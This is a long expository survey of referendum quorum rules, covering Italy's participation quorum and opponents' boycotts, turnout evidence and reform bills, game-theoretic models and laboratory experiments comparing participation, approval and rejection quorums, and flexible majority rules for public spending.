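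The test treats the number of supporters who voted as fixed, but a boycott may reduce that number too, because the campaign is quieter and supporters who expect turnout to fall short of the quorum have little reason to vote. The test also does not cover what would have happened without a quorum. Opponents would then have had good reason to vote, so the 34 majorities for yes do not show that the public wanted all those repeals.

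*Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) compares all the referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that then belonged to the European Union. It estimates that a participation quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points, and attributes this to opponents of a change staying home when they expect to be outnumbered. The estimate is rough because countries did not adopt their quorums at random. A country where anyone with enough signatures can force a vote on a minor law, for example, may have low turnout for that reason.

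An effect of that size also leaves much of Italy's low turnout unexplained, since adding ten points to the 2025 figure would have brought it to only about 40%. Poggi (2025) cites an analysis by the Istituto Cattaneo, a research institute in Bologna, which found that turnout did not collapse that year. It was 30.6% among residents of Italy, against an average of 27.3% in repeal referendums since 2000, excluding 2011. *Modifica all'articolo 75 della Costituzione in materia di quorum* (Maiorino, Cataldi and Gaudiano, 2025), a bill from three Five Star Movement senators, attributes the referendums' failures partly to their subjects.

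Kouba and Haman (2021) studied when people choose to boycott, using votes on whether to remove the mayor in 376 Peruvian municipalities. All had a 50% quorum, so the data cannot show how the quorum affected turnout. Boycotts were more likely where voters could coordinate more easily, and the mayor's personal traits made no difference. Much of the pattern fits strategic calculation in close contests, but past experience and the example of nearby places explained it about as well. Such learning would fit Italy, where opponents went on voting for years before boycotts became routine.

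### The same question with and without a quorum

Italy's five constitutional referendums offer a comparison within one country. Turnout was 34% in 2001, 52% in 2006, about 65% in 2016, 51% in 2020 and 55.7% in 2026. The 2001 vote shows that turnout can be very low even when nobody has anything to gain from a boycott. Turnout exceeded 50% in the other four, a level that repeal referendums have reached only once since 1995.

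Italians have voted under both rules on whether to separate the careers of judges and public prosecutors, who belong to a single profession in Italy. In June 2022, about 21% of the electorate voted on a repeal question that proposed the separation. Of those who voted, 74% were in favour, but the result was void. In March 2026, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government put a constitutional amendment to the voters that would have established a firm separation. Verfassungsblog's *No, Grazie* (2026) gives the result as 53.2% against on a turnout of 55.7%, which it calls unexpectedly high.

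When opponents could not win by staying home, 29% of the electorate voted no, more than the entire turnout four years earlier. A large yes majority under a participation quorum is therefore poor evidence of what the public thinks.

The two votes differed in more than the quorum. The 2026 amendment would also have created separate governing bodies for judges and prosecutors and a new disciplinary court. By polling day the referendum had turned into a vote on the government, according to *Italian voters reject proposed judicial reforms in referendum* (Rainsford, 2026). That would have drawn people to the polls with or without a quorum.

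### Keep it, lower it or abolish it

The argument for keeping a quorum is that without one, a minority of the electorate could repeal an act of Parliament. One of the 2022 referendum questions proposed repealing the Severino law, which bars people with certain criminal convictions from public office. It won 54% of the valid votes, but those yes voters made up only 11% of the electorate. With no quorum and the same turnout, those 5.8 million people would have repealed the law, although more opponents would presumably have voted if the result had counted.

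Parrini, Giorgis and colleagues (2025), senators of the centre-left Democratic Party, share this worry in *Modifiche all'articolo 75 della Costituzione concernenti l'aumento del numero delle firme necessarie*, a bill they introduced nine days after the 2025 votes failed. It would keep a quorum but set it at half the number of people who voted in the last election for the Chamber of Deputies, to remove the effect of people who never vote. It would also raise the number of signatures required from 500,000 to 800,000. The electorate has grown from about 29 million in 1948 to 51 million, and signatures are easier to collect online. *Modifica dell'articolo 75 della Costituzione* (Gasparri, Paroli and colleagues, 2025), a bill from the centre-right party Forza Italia, would also raise the number of signatures. The constitutional reform that voters rejected in December 2016 would have set a lower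 quorum, of the same kind as in the Democratic Party bill, for proposals that more than 800,000 people had signed.

A citizens' bill of November 2025, the Senato della Repubblica's *Modifica all'articolo 75, quarto comma, della Costituzione, per abolire il quorum* (2025), would abolish the quorum. Its sponsors argue that the quorum lets minorities block referendums by abstaining and removes the incentive to debate. They add that it endangers the secret ballot, because if opponents stay home, anyone seen at a polling station is probably a supporter. They also object to the way it counts Italians abroad. About six million are on the register but only about 20% vote, so turnout among residents has to reach roughly 54% for overall turnout to reach 50%. In response to fears of a flood of proposals, they report that only two of thirty had collected 500,000 signatures on the free online platform.

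They also reject a lower quorum, because it would leave the reason to boycott in place. The figures partly support this. About 64% of voters in Italy took part in the 2022 general election, so the Democratic Party's bill would have set the quorum for 2025 at half that, about 32%. A boycott can change the result when supporters number between half the quorum and the full quorum. That range is now 25 to 50% of the electorate, and the bill would make it 16 to 32%. A proposal as popular as the one in 1999 would be safe from a boycott, but most of the questions since 1997 drew yes votes from between 16 and 27% of the electorate, which is inside the new range. The employment questions of 2025 would still have failed by a point or two of turnout, and a small number of additional no votes would have passed them by raising turnout to the quorum.

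Parliament has not changed the quorum so far. Articolotre's *Referendum abrogativo* (2026) still described it as in force in November 2026, and named the boycott as one of the main reasons most repeal referendums fail.

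## Turnout and approval quorums compared in models and the laboratory

Italy has always used the same turnout quorum for repeal votes, so its record cannot show how an approval quorum would have changed them. Some economists have compared the two rules by working out how rational voters would behave under each, and others by paying students to vote under both.

### What one vote is worth

*Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023) analyses quorums using a simple version of the pivotal voting model from the first section. Each voter supports the proposal with a known probability, and knows their own preference but nobody else's. Winning is worth 1 and voting costs c, so people vote only if the expected benefit of their vote is at least c.

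Suppose there are five voters and no quorum. Each voter has a 60% chance of supporting the proposal, and voting has a cost of 0.1. If everyone else votes, one voter's ballot matters only when the other four split two against two, which has a probability of 6 × 0.6² × 0.4², or about 35%. The ballot then turns a coin flip into a certain win, a gain of 0.5, so the expected benefit of voting is about 0.17. This is more than the cost for voters on both sides, so everyone voting is an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by being the only one to abstain.

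With a participation quorum of three, it is also an equilibrium for supporters to vote and opponents to stay home. An opponent who votes changes the result only when exactly two other people have voted yes, which again has a probability of 35%. The no vote then brings turnout to three, and the proposal passes by two to one. Voting therefore has an expected benefit of −0.35 for an opponent, even before subtracting the cost of voting. For a supporter, the expected benefit is 0.35, because a third yes vote would complete the quorum.

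All five people voting is still an equilibrium under this quorum, because turnout would be at least four even if one person stayed home. Vorobyev and colleagues call the pattern in which opponents stay home an *abstention equilibrium*. In a *coordination equilibrium*, opponents vote with positive probability. Nobody voting is also an equilibrium, since one person cannot meet a quorum of two or more. The model does not determine which of these a real group would reach.

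### If voting is free

In *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, Maniquet and Morelli (2013) assume that voting is no burden and that nobody knows exactly how many people will be able to vote. Under an approval quorum, a no vote can defeat a proposal but can never help it pass. Opponents can therefore only gain by voting, so they all vote, and so do supporters. In a large electorate, a proposal almost always passes if it has a majority and enough supporters to meet the quorum, and fails otherwise.

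Under a participation quorum, there is always an equilibrium in which every opponent stays home. Maniquet and Morelli show that this equilibrium can produce two kinds of error. A popular proposal fails if its supporters cannot fill the quorum alone, as has happened in Italy. An unpopular proposal can also pass, as when 320 opponents stay home and 310 supporters meet a quorum of 300. If only one opponent voted, that vote could not outweigh 310 yes votes, and it could complete the quorum if fewer supporters turned up than expected. Maniquet and Morelli find the second error very plausible when supporters only just exceed the quorum, and less so when they exceed it by a wide margin.

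Maniquet and Morelli's main theorem concerns a planner who wants a proposal to pass if it has majority support and enough people hold an opinion either way. They prove that an approval quorum serves this planner at least as well as a participation quorum of the same size, even though the participation quorum seems designed for the purpose.

The advantage comes entirely from avoiding the second error. When 250 supporters face 100 opponents and the quorum is 300, both rules fail under the theorem's criterion. The advantage disappears at a quorum of one half, because opponents cannot outnumber supporters who make up half the electorate. The theorem is therefore no reason for Italy to replace its participation quorum with an approval quorum of 50%.

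Maniquet and Morelli extend their argument to people who do not know whether a proposal would help them. In one example, the approval quorum is 20%. Committed supporters make up 10% of the electorate, and another 5% know whether the proposal is good and vote accordingly. A further 40% want it to pass only if it is good, but cannot tell whether it is. If each of them votes yes with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise stays home, the yes vote is 23% when the proposal is good and 18% when it is bad, so only a good proposal meets the quorum. But this requires people who know little about the proposal to calculate carefully. If they voted yes with a probability of 0.1, a good proposal would fail, and at 0.3 a bad one would pass.

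### If voting has a cost

The argument that opponents always vote under an approval quorum fails if voting has even a very small cost. Suppose voting costs one cent and an opponent expects all the other opponents to stay home. If the quorum is at least two, any proposal that meets it has at least two yes votes, which a single no vote cannot match, so the opponent stays home. The opponent would also stay home under a participation quorum, where a lone no vote can help the proposal pass rather than merely being useless.

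Vorobyev and colleagues prove that participation and approval quorums of equal size have the same equilibria in which opponents abstain. Every vote cast in these equilibria is a yes vote, so a supporter's vote completes either quorum in the same circumstances. In the five-voter example, a supporter has a 35% chance of casting the decisive third vote under either rule.

Turnout and approval quorums can differ only in their coordination equilibria. Vorobyev and colleagues solved the model numerically and found that the differences in turnout, results and welfare are small even in those equilibria. Whether a coordination equilibrium exists matters more. Under an approval quorum, it exists for a narrower range of opinion and voting costs, and it never exists if the quorum is above half the electorate. Once more than half the electorate has voted yes, votes against cannot change the result, so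 opponents have no reason to vote.

Maniquet and Morelli also consider voting costs and conclude that they do not change their results. But their model allows negative costs, so some people may vote because they enjoy it or feel they should. If enough opponents do so, others may have a real chance of winning by joining them. Whether an approval quorum keeps opponents voting therefore depends partly on how many people would vote anyway.

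### A quorum of one half, or none

Vorobyev and colleagues measure welfare as voters' average gain from the result minus their voting costs. In the five-voter example, if everyone votes, the proposal passes exactly when at least three people support it, and the total cost is 0.5. If opponents stay home and the quorum is three, the proposal passes in the same cases, but only three people vote on average, so the expected cost is 0.3. With a quorum just above half the electorate, the yes votes alone show whether a majority supports the proposal, so opponents don't need to vote. An approval quorum of three also removes the higher-cost equilibrium in which everyone votes.

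The example fits what Vorobyev and colleagues recommend, either an approval quorum close to half the electorate or no quorum. They looked for the rule that does the least harm in the worst case. A given quorum can be the best choice at one level of support and the worst at another, and rule-makers seldom know how much support future proposals will have.

A year earlier, the same three economists had found that having no participation quorum is never optimal when the planner knows how popular the proposal is and can set the quorum accordingly (Matveenko, Valei and Vorobyev, 2022, *Participation quorum when voting is costly*). In the five-voter example, a planner who knows that support is 60% can reduce the cost of voting from 0.5 to 0.3 by introducing a quorum of three, provided that opponents respond by staying home. When support is unknown, the economists also regard a quorum of half the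 electorate or no quorum as reasonable choices.

An impact score does not solve the planner's problem, because it measures a proposal's stakes and not its support. The model also gives a reason to doubt that important proposals need a higher participation quorum. The model measures c relative to what a voter stands to gain, so higher stakes mean a lower c. If c is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone votes under any quorum short of full turnout. But the abstention equilibrium remains, and a higher quorum makes a boycott more likely to succeed.

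Vorobyev and colleagues illustrate their results with groups of seven and ten, but a quorum of one half works much worse in a large electorate. With 1,001 voters and an approval quorum of 501, the chance that one more yes vote completes the quorum is at most about 2.5%. If the effort of voting outweighs 2.5% of what supporters stand to gain, none of them votes and every proposal fails, however popular. A quorum of one half might work for a board of directors, but Italian repeal questions since 1997 have rarely received yes votes from half the electorate.

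### Parties that bring out the vote

The pivotal voting model has trouble explaining why anyone votes in a national referendum. In the five-voter example, everyone votes if the cost of voting is no more than 0.17. With 1,001 voters and the same 60% support, the limit is less than one ten-billionth. In *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, Herrera and Mattozzi (2010) therefore leave out pivotal votes and assume that people vote because a party has persuaded or helped them to.

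In their model, one party supports the proposal and the other defends the status quo. Each decides how much to spend on mobilising its own side, without knowing how many supporters each side has. More spending brings more people to the polls, but each extra unit brings fewer than the last. The table gives their numerical example, in which winning is worth 4 to each party.

| Participation quorum | Spending by supporters | Spending by opponents | Expected turnout | Chance of passing |
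|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0.96 | 0 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 1.19 | 0 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Once the quorum is high enough, the opponents' party stops spending and hopes for a low turnout. In one example, a quorum of 40% lowers expected turnout from 50% to 35%. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. A legislature that wants turnout of 40% in that example should set the quorum at about 12%. Opponents would then stop mobilising only in votes where turnout would have been below 40% anyway.

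A quorum can also help the side it is meant to restrain. With a 25% quorum, the proposal is more likely to pass than with none, because its supporters no longer face an active opposing campaign and only need to reach the quorum. The model exaggerates the fall in turnout because it assumes that nobody votes without being mobilised. If some people vote out of habit, both parties may keep campaigning at higher quorums.

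In an earlier draft of the paper, Herrera and Mattozzi conclude that participation and approval quorums always lead to the same equilibria. Maniquet and Morelli accept that the difference between the two rules disappears if party campaigns determine who votes. An opponent of the proposal who decides alone whether to vote may see some value in voting no under an approval quorum, but a party that can win by doing nothing saves its money under either rule.

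A quorum may also encourage supporters to organise. Charléty, Fagart and Souam (2017) model company votes in *Quorum Rules and Shareholder Power* and find equilibria in which a minimum quorum leads one or more shareholders to form voting coalitions in favour of a resolution.

Herrera and Mattozzi also cite evidence from Oregon, which in 1997 introduced a 50% participation quorum for local property tax measures. Of 1,117 measures, 141 failed because of the quorum, and turnout was above 40% in four fifths of these. Half of the failed measures would have passed if enough more people had voted to meet the quorum, even if all of them had voted no. Opponents of those measures were therefore better off staying home than voting no, though this does not prove that they stayed home on purpose.

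### Paying students to vote

Laboratory experiments can show which equilibrium people reach. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015), in *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, found that both types of quorum reduced turnout and made boycotts by defenders of the status quo far more likely. The effect was larger under a participation quorum.

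In their 2019 experiment, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues added a small bonus for everyone who voted, to represent the satisfaction some people get from doing their civic duty. In Heidelberg, 216 students took part in 24 groups of nine, and each group voted 48 times. Before each vote, a computer assigned every student to support or oppose change, and the students knew the odds of each assignment.

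Winning was worth 425 points, the bonus was 25 points, and the cost of voting was a random number from 0 to 100. Before learning the cost, students stated the most they would pay to vote, and they voted if the cost was no higher. A student who named a price of 40 therefore had about a 40% chance of voting, and one who named zero was in effect boycotting the vote.

Every group held some votes without a quorum and others under one of three quorum rules. Eight groups had a participation quorum of four, and eight had an approval quorum of three. The other eight had a *rejection quorum* of four, under which four no votes defeat a proposal even if five people vote yes. The table shows average turnout when the odds made one side twice as large as the other.

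| Rule | Supporters when in the majority | Opponents when in the minority | Supporters when in the minority | Opponents when in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quorum | 66% | 31% | 31% | 66% |
| Participation quorum of 4 | 76% | 20% | 40% | 39% |
| Approval quorum of 3 | 69% | 31% | 33% | 58% |
| Rejection quorum of 4 | 61% | 43% | 27% | 63% |

The participation quorum reduced turnout among opponents, whether they were in the majority or the minority, and increased it among supporters. Across all the odds in the experiment, overall turnout averaged about 48% under the participation quorum, 55% under the approval quorum and 56% with no quorum.

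Boycotts followed the same pattern. The regression estimates imply that a typical opponent in a clear minority had roughly a one in three chance of refusing to vote at any price under the participation quorum, compared with about 2% under an approval quorum or no quorum.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues also calculated how often each side would win, given how the students voted. The next table converts their figures into the chance that the larger side wins.

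| Rule | 3 for, 6 against | 4 for, 5 against | 5 for, 4 against | 6 for, 3 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quorum | 89% | 66% | 66% | 89% |
| Participation quorum of 4 | 84% | 61% | 62% | 78% |
| Approval quorum of 3 | 93% | 70% | 62% | 85% |
| Rejection quorum of 4 | 96% | 81% | 48% | 80% |

The participation quorum made the majority less likely to get its way in every case. It helped minorities block change that most of the group wanted and pass change that most did not want. The approval quorum made every proposal slightly less likely to pass, which helped majorities that opposed change as much as it hurt majorities that wanted it.

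The comparison somewhat favours the approval quorum, because that quorum was smaller. If opponents stayed home, meeting the participation quorum took four yes votes, while meeting the approval quorum took only three. This difference may explain some of the gap between 78% and 85% in the last column.

The bonus probably explains why boycotts under an approval quorum disappeared between the two experiments. On average, a quarter of the students had a voting cost below the bonus, so they gained from voting whatever the result. An opponent could therefore expect some others to vote. In theory, the bonus reduces the number of equilibria under the approval quorum from five to one, but three remain under the participation quorum, including one in which opponents boycott. The experiments support Maniquet and Morelli's conclusion about approval quorums as long as enough people vote out of duty.

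The students did not always behave as the model predicts. With no quorum and one side twice as large as the other, the model predicts turnout of 85% in the smaller group and 72% in the larger, but actual turnout was 31% and 66%. Being in the minority discouraged people from voting in this experiment. Unlike a well-run minority organisation, the students had no leaders and could not coordinate.

### Rules that make opponents turn out

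Under the rejection quorum, opponents win by voting, so they have no reason to boycott. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a Quorum*, suggest limiting the number of no votes in this way. In the experiment, however, a majority of five who wanted change would have won less than half the time under this rule. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues recommend it only for decisions that should need a broad consensus.

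Laruelle and Valenciano also describe a majority rule that treats people who stay home as if they had voted no. Indifferent voters can cast a blank ballot, which does not count for either side. If 250 of 1,000 voters say yes, 100 say no and 650 are indifferent, the proposal passes only if at least 501 of the indifferent voters cast blank ballots. Opponents cannot gain by staying home instead of voting no, but the rule depends heavily on people who have no interest in the result. Laruelle and Valenciano knew of no parliament that had used it.

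### Raising the quorum one step at a time

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues tested one level of each quorum. Hizen (2012), in *A Referendum Experiment with Participation Quorums*, varied the level from round to round, as a quorum that rises with impact would vary from vote to vote. At Hokkaido University in Japan, 78 students formed six groups of 13 and voted 20 times each. Voting was free, so students had no reason to abstain except to make the vote fail. Members of the winning side received 200 yen and the losers received nothing. If turnout fell short of the quorum, everyone received 100 yen.

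In three of the six groups, each student had a 60% chance of joining side A and a 40% chance of joining side B. The table gives turnout for those three groups and, for all six, the number of votes that failed to meet the quorum.

| Quorum, out of 13 | Turnout on side A | Turnout on side B | Votes that missed the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 89% | 0 of 18 |
| 5 | 100% | 78% | 0 of 18 |
| 7 | 95% | 25% | 2 of 24 |
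| 9 | 88% | 20% | 12 of 18 |
| 11 | 83% | 15% | 17 of 18 |
| 13 | 78% | 11% | 12 of 12 |

Side B's turnout fell sharply when the quorum rose from five to seven, but its boycott rarely worked at seven because side A could usually fill most or all of the quorum itself. At nine, two thirds of the votes failed, which fits the abstention condition.

The smaller side won in only three of the 120 rounds. Each time, side B happened to have seven members, but too many of them abstained, apparently because they expected to be in the minority. Minorities blocking a proposal were therefore a much more common problem than minorities passing one, although the larger side's turnout was high throughout, which left a minority little chance of passing anything.

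Real opponents have a stronger reason to boycott than Hizen's students did. A failed vote gave the students half the prize, while opponents in a referendum keep the status quo, which is all they wanted. But the 13 people in the classroom could see after each round whether a boycott had worked. Hizen notes that in a large electorate a boycott needs strong leadership or reliable expectations about what others will do.

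### Whether a low-turnout win shows who cares more

In most of these models and experiments, everyone has the same amount at stake, so a minority's victory looks like a mistake. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a minority can win because it cares more. This result assumes that voting costs are spread evenly near zero. Only people with costs close to zero vote in a large electorate, so under this assumption people with twice as much at stake are about twice as likely to vote, and the side with the larger total stake gets more votes.

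For this to work, both sides must face the same distribution of voting costs, but an organisation changes the costs of its own members. Suppose 90,000 people would each lose $10 from a proposal and 10,000 would each gain $30. The majority has $900,000 at stake and the minority $300,000, so the proposal should fail. If the minority's organisation drives its members to the polls, so that four times as many of them can vote at almost no cost, their votes count as if they had $1.2 million at stake, and the proposal passes. The vote totals would look the same if the minority had cared four times as much.

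The same holds for money in Herrera and Mattozzi's model, where turnout on each side depends on what its party spends. Low turnout can also leave the result to chance. In a model of shareholder voting, *Free riders and Underdogs* finds an equilibrium in which some people on both sides stay home, the average result is a tie, and the favourite loses half the time. At medium voting costs, the chance of an unrepresentative result peaks at 35%.

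People also have to know what they stand to lose. Maniquet and Morelli mention a common fear behind participation quorums, that an informed and motivated minority will push through a reform without the majority noticing that it harms them. In that case the majority's low turnout reflects ignorance, and the minority's victory does not increase total welfare.

Even if turnout does reflect stakes, standard quorum rules are not the best way to use that information, as Grüner and Tröger (2018) show in *Linear voting rules*. They find that when voting is voluntary and costly, the rule with the greatest total benefit gives yes and no votes fixed weights, adds them up, and keeps a default option unless the total reaches a threshold. A rule that requires yes votes to exceed no votes by at least 10% of the electorate has this form, but standard quorum rules do not.

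The argument from stakes is weakest for a minority that blocks a proposal by boycotting the vote. Voting takes some effort, so people who vote show that they care at least a little, but someone who would lose a dollar can stay home as effortlessly as someone who would lose a house. Under a supermajority rule, opponents have to vote to block a proposal, so their success at least shows that they were willing to make that effort.

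## Majority rules that depend on the size of the proposal

Besides setting a quorum, a group can change the share of votes that a proposal needs to win. Economists have worked out which share gives the group the greatest total benefit. That share depends mainly on how much the losers lose compared with what the winners gain, and that ratio is not always higher for a large proposal than for a small one.

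### When the best majority is more than half

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which rule people would choose before knowing which proposals they would support, if winning and losing always mattered equally. Such people would want results to match their own preferences as often as possible. In a group of five, where each person is equally likely to be for or against a proposal, a member gets the preferred result 69% of the time under simple majority. If a proposal needs all five votes, the figure falls to 53%, because a single opponent can defeat four supporters. Rae showed that simple majority is best when the stakes are equal on both sides, and Michael Taylor and others generalised the result.

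The best share changes if losers lose more than winners gain. Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, derive it from a comparison of totals. Suppose a of n people support a proposal, supporters gain G on average and opponents lose L on average. The proposal has a positive total benefit when aG > (n − a)L, which means that

a/n > L / (G + L).

If each winner gains $10 and each loser loses $30, the required share is 30/40, or three quarters. In an electorate of 1,000, 750 supporters gain $7,500 and 250 opponents lose $7,500, so the proposal breaks even. With 751 supporters, total gains exceed total losses by $40. In a group of five, three quarters is 3.75, so the proposal needs four votes. If each winner gained three times what each loser lost, a quarter of the votes would be enough, and a minority ought to win.

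If gains and losses both grow a hundredfold, the required share is still three quarters. The share depends on how losses compare with gains, which the amounts of money and numbers of people in Montenegro's impact score do not measure. Reversibility comes closer to measuring this, because a group can vote again after wrongly rejecting a proposal but may be stuck with one it wrongly approved. Rosar analyses Britain's 2016 referendum this way, since Leave was hard to undo while Remain only postponed the final decision. One remedy in Rosar's model is to make Remain permanent too if it wins by a large enough margin, and otherwise to hold a new vote. The size of the majority required for Leave then matters less.

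The likelihood of losing does not affect the best threshold either. If losses are common, more people vote no, so the count already reflects them. People do not seem to find this intuitive. Engelmann and colleagues asked 130 participants, in groups of five, to choose thresholds for 21 different distributions of gains and losses before learning their own. In one distribution, each person has a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5, and the best rule requires four yes votes. Participants chose higher thresholds when losses were larger, but they stayed too close to one half, and they also raised the threshold when losses were only more likely. About 73% never chose a rule that lets one person decide the outcome, although such a rule was best in a third of the cases. If everyone then voted selfishly, the groups would lose more than a third of the achievable benefit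 because of these choices.

Schmitz and Tröger (2012), in *The (sub-)optimality of the majority rule*, ask whether simple majority can fall short even when neither option has larger stakes on average. They look for the best rule under which nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others do. Such a rule can count supporters but cannot weigh how strongly people say they feel, because everyone would exaggerate. Simple majority is the best of these rules if people's preferences are independent, or if one person's strong preference makes similar preferences among the others more likely. A supermajority rule can do better if people in the minority tend to care more.

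In an example from Schmitz and Tröger's 2010 draft, three people vote on a change. When they disagree, the two on the same side usually have 1 each at stake, and the third has 3. If two want the change, simple majority adopts it and the group loses 1 overall. If only one wants it, simple majority rejects it and the group misses an overall gain of 1. Requiring all three votes prevents the harmful change but still rejects the beneficial one. Adopting a change whenever an odd number of people want it would get both cases right, but Schmitz and Tröger consider this rule fragile.

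In all these models, the status quo continues if a proposal fails. In *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, Jehiel and Compte instead consider a committee that keeps receiving proposals until it adopts one. Unanimity causes long delays, while a low threshold lets poor proposals through. The best threshold equals the probability that a member benefits more than average from a proposal. They assume this probability is the same for every proposal. Suppose a proposal makes 80% of members better off by 5 each and leaves the other 20% worse off by 10 each. The average benefit is 2, which 80% of members exceed, so the best threshold is 80%.

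For the same numbers, the formula L/(G + L) gives two thirds, because it compares the proposal with the status quo. A committee that can wait for another proposal should instead compare the current one with the value of waiting. If waiting is worth 2 to each member, accepting the proposal means that each member of the larger group gains 3 and each member of the smaller group loses 12, so the formula gives 12/(3 + 12), or 80%.

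### A majority that rises with the bill

Erlenmaier and Gersbach (2001), in *Flexible Majority Rules*, proposed letting the required majority depend on the proposal itself. Gersbach (2017), in *Flexible Majority Rules in democracyville*, surveys the many forms that such rules can take. One of them, in Gersbach (2011), *On the limits of democracy*, depends on the tax bill. A project is worth V_h to each winner and V_l to everyone else, where V_l may be negative, and costs an average of T per person in taxes. The benefits exceed the costs if the share of winners is above

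q* = (T − V_l) / (V_h − V_l).

Suppose a road is worth $100 to each person who would use it and −$20 to everyone else because of the noise. If the road costs $10 per person, it is worth building when more than 25% of people would use it. At a cost of $40 the required share is 50%, and at $70 it is 75%. But if the benefits, the noise and the $10 cost all doubled, the share would still be 25%, so the threshold rises with the cost only if the benefits do not rise in proportion.

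A minority could abuse a 25% threshold, so Gersbach adds rules about who pays. Only people who vote with the winning side can be taxed, proposals cannot include cash subsidies, and a proposer whose plan does not lead to a project may have to pay a fee. If 30% of people would use the $10 road, they could vote for it and pay about $33 each. The others would pay nothing but would still have to live with the noise. These restrictions stop a minority from spending other people's money, but they also require public ballots, which make it easier for an organisation to pressure its members.

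Gersbach compares this system with the best fixed majority under otherwise identical rules. In one numerical example, the fixed majority loses 53% of the benefit that the flexible rule achieves. When the project is worth twice as much to its supporters, the loss is 7%.

The formula requires V_l, which votes do not reveal, because someone who would lose $5 votes no just as someone who would lose $50 does. Gersbach proves that if the people who write the constitution know neither the size of the gains nor that of the losses, no set of rules can guarantee the best decision. Anyone who wants a threshold to reflect the harm to opponents therefore has to estimate that harm, and the opponents have a reason to exaggerate it.

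Inequality in a division of money is easier to measure, since the proposal states the amounts. *Dividing resources by flexible majority rules* (Gersbach, 2004) examines rules under which the required majority may rise with the largest gap between two people's shares. Under simple majority, 51 of 100 people can divide $1,000 among themselves and leave the other 49 with nothing. A flexible rule could let an equal division pass with 51 votes but require many more for an unequal one. Gersbach finds that such rules lead to an even division if people are patient enough.

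### Voting on one level at a time

Many decisions are about how much to spend rather than whether to spend. A group can make them by voting on a series of increases, as the economist Howard Bowen proposed in 1943. *Semi-flexible majority rules for public good provision* (Gersbach and Tejada, 2024) describes a version in which the first increase needs one vote, each later one needs more, and the last needs everyone's. Voting stops when an increase fails.

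Suppose five citizens are deciding how much to spend on a park. If they spend x, each pays x/5 and receives a benefit of t·√x, so each extra unit of spending adds less benefit than the last. The valuation t is 4 for keen citizens and 2 for lukewarm ones. The total benefit after costs is greatest when x is the square of half the sum of the five valuations. The best level of spending therefore has six possible values, from 25 if nobody is keen to 100 if everybody is.

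| Spending | Votes needed | Net benefit, lukewarm citizen | Net benefit, keen citizen | Total with 2 keen and 3 lukewarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Starting level | 5.0 | 15.0 | 45 |
| 36 | 1 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 48 |
| 49 | 2 | 4.2 | 18.2 | 49 |
| 64 | 3 | 3.2 | 19.2 | 48 |
| 81 | 4 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 45 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 40 |

Keen citizens gain from every increase and vote for it, while lukewarm citizens lose and vote against it. With two keen citizens, the increases to 36 and 49 pass and the increase to 64 fails. Spending stops at 49, where the total is greatest.

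This works for any number of keen citizens. If h of the five are keen, the increase that needs j votes changes the total benefit by 1 + 2(h − j). The change is positive when h is at least j, which is also when the increase has enough votes to pass. Simple majority does worse because it goes to one extreme or the other. With two keen citizens, it leaves spending at 25 and the total benefit at 45. With three, it raises spending to 100 and produces a total benefit of 60, whereas spending of 64 would have produced a total benefit of 64.

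The rule lets a minority both raise spending and block increases. One keen citizen can raise spending from 25 to 36 against the wishes of the other four, gaining 1.8 while each of them loses 0.2. At the top of the scale, one lukewarm citizen can block the increase from 81 to 100, avoiding a loss of 1.8 but denying the other four a gain of 0.2 each. The minority has more at stake in both cases, but a majority may still object to losing. Gersbach's 2017 survey discusses this drawback and the option of requiring at least a majority for every proposal. With two keen citizens, that requirement would leave spending at 25.

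### Adding a second stage

Another response, Gersbach and Tejada's semi-flexible rule, uses the series of increases only to choose a default. In a second stage, the citizens vote on the levels again, this time from highest to lowest. The default or a higher level needs at least three of the five votes to pass, and the highest levels need four or five. Any level below the default needs all five. If no level gets enough votes, the default takes effect.

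With three keen citizens, the default is 64. In the second stage, 100 and 81 fail because they need five and four votes, and then 64 passes with three. With two keen citizens, the default is 49. These two vote for every level from 100 down to 49 but never have the three votes they need, and they refuse to go any lower, so spending is 49 although only two people voted for it.

Gersbach and Tejada acknowledge that a minority can still change the status quo in this way. They point out that if each round of voting has a small cost, there is an equilibrium in which everyone votes for 49 when it comes up, because they can all see that it will be the result anyway.

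In the basic model, the semi-flexible rule always leads to the same spending as the series of increases alone. It can do better if people learn from the early votes. Gersbach and Tejada give the example of a low-income town voting on parks, renovations and infrastructure. Some residents oppose the plan because of the taxes, but change their minds once they see that enough others support it for the town to attract visitors and businesses. A second stage lets them act on this.

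### More than two valuations

These results depend on everyone having one of two valuations. Gersbach and Tejada show that a third can give a citizen a reason to misreport. In their example, three citizens report their valuations, which can be 1, 2 or 4, and a formula picks the spending level that would be best if the reports were true. A citizen with a valuation of 2 expects the other two to have valuations of 1. Reporting honestly leads to spending of 4 and gives this citizen a net benefit of 2.67. Claiming a valuation of 4 raises spending to 9 and the citizen's net benefit to 3, but each of the others loses 0.67, so the total net benefit falls from 4 to 3. It follows that with three or more valuations, no procedure can always reach the greatest total benefit.

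In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2017) look instead for the rule with the best average result. They allow many valuations, but the options must have a natural order, such as from less spending to more. Each voter has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Voters must also be ordered by their taste for spending, so that if one prefers the higher of two levels, everyone with a stronger taste does too. Gershkov and colleagues prove that a sequence of votes, with a separate threshold for each option, can reproduce any rule that treats voters alike, respects unanimous wishes and gives nobody a reason to lie.

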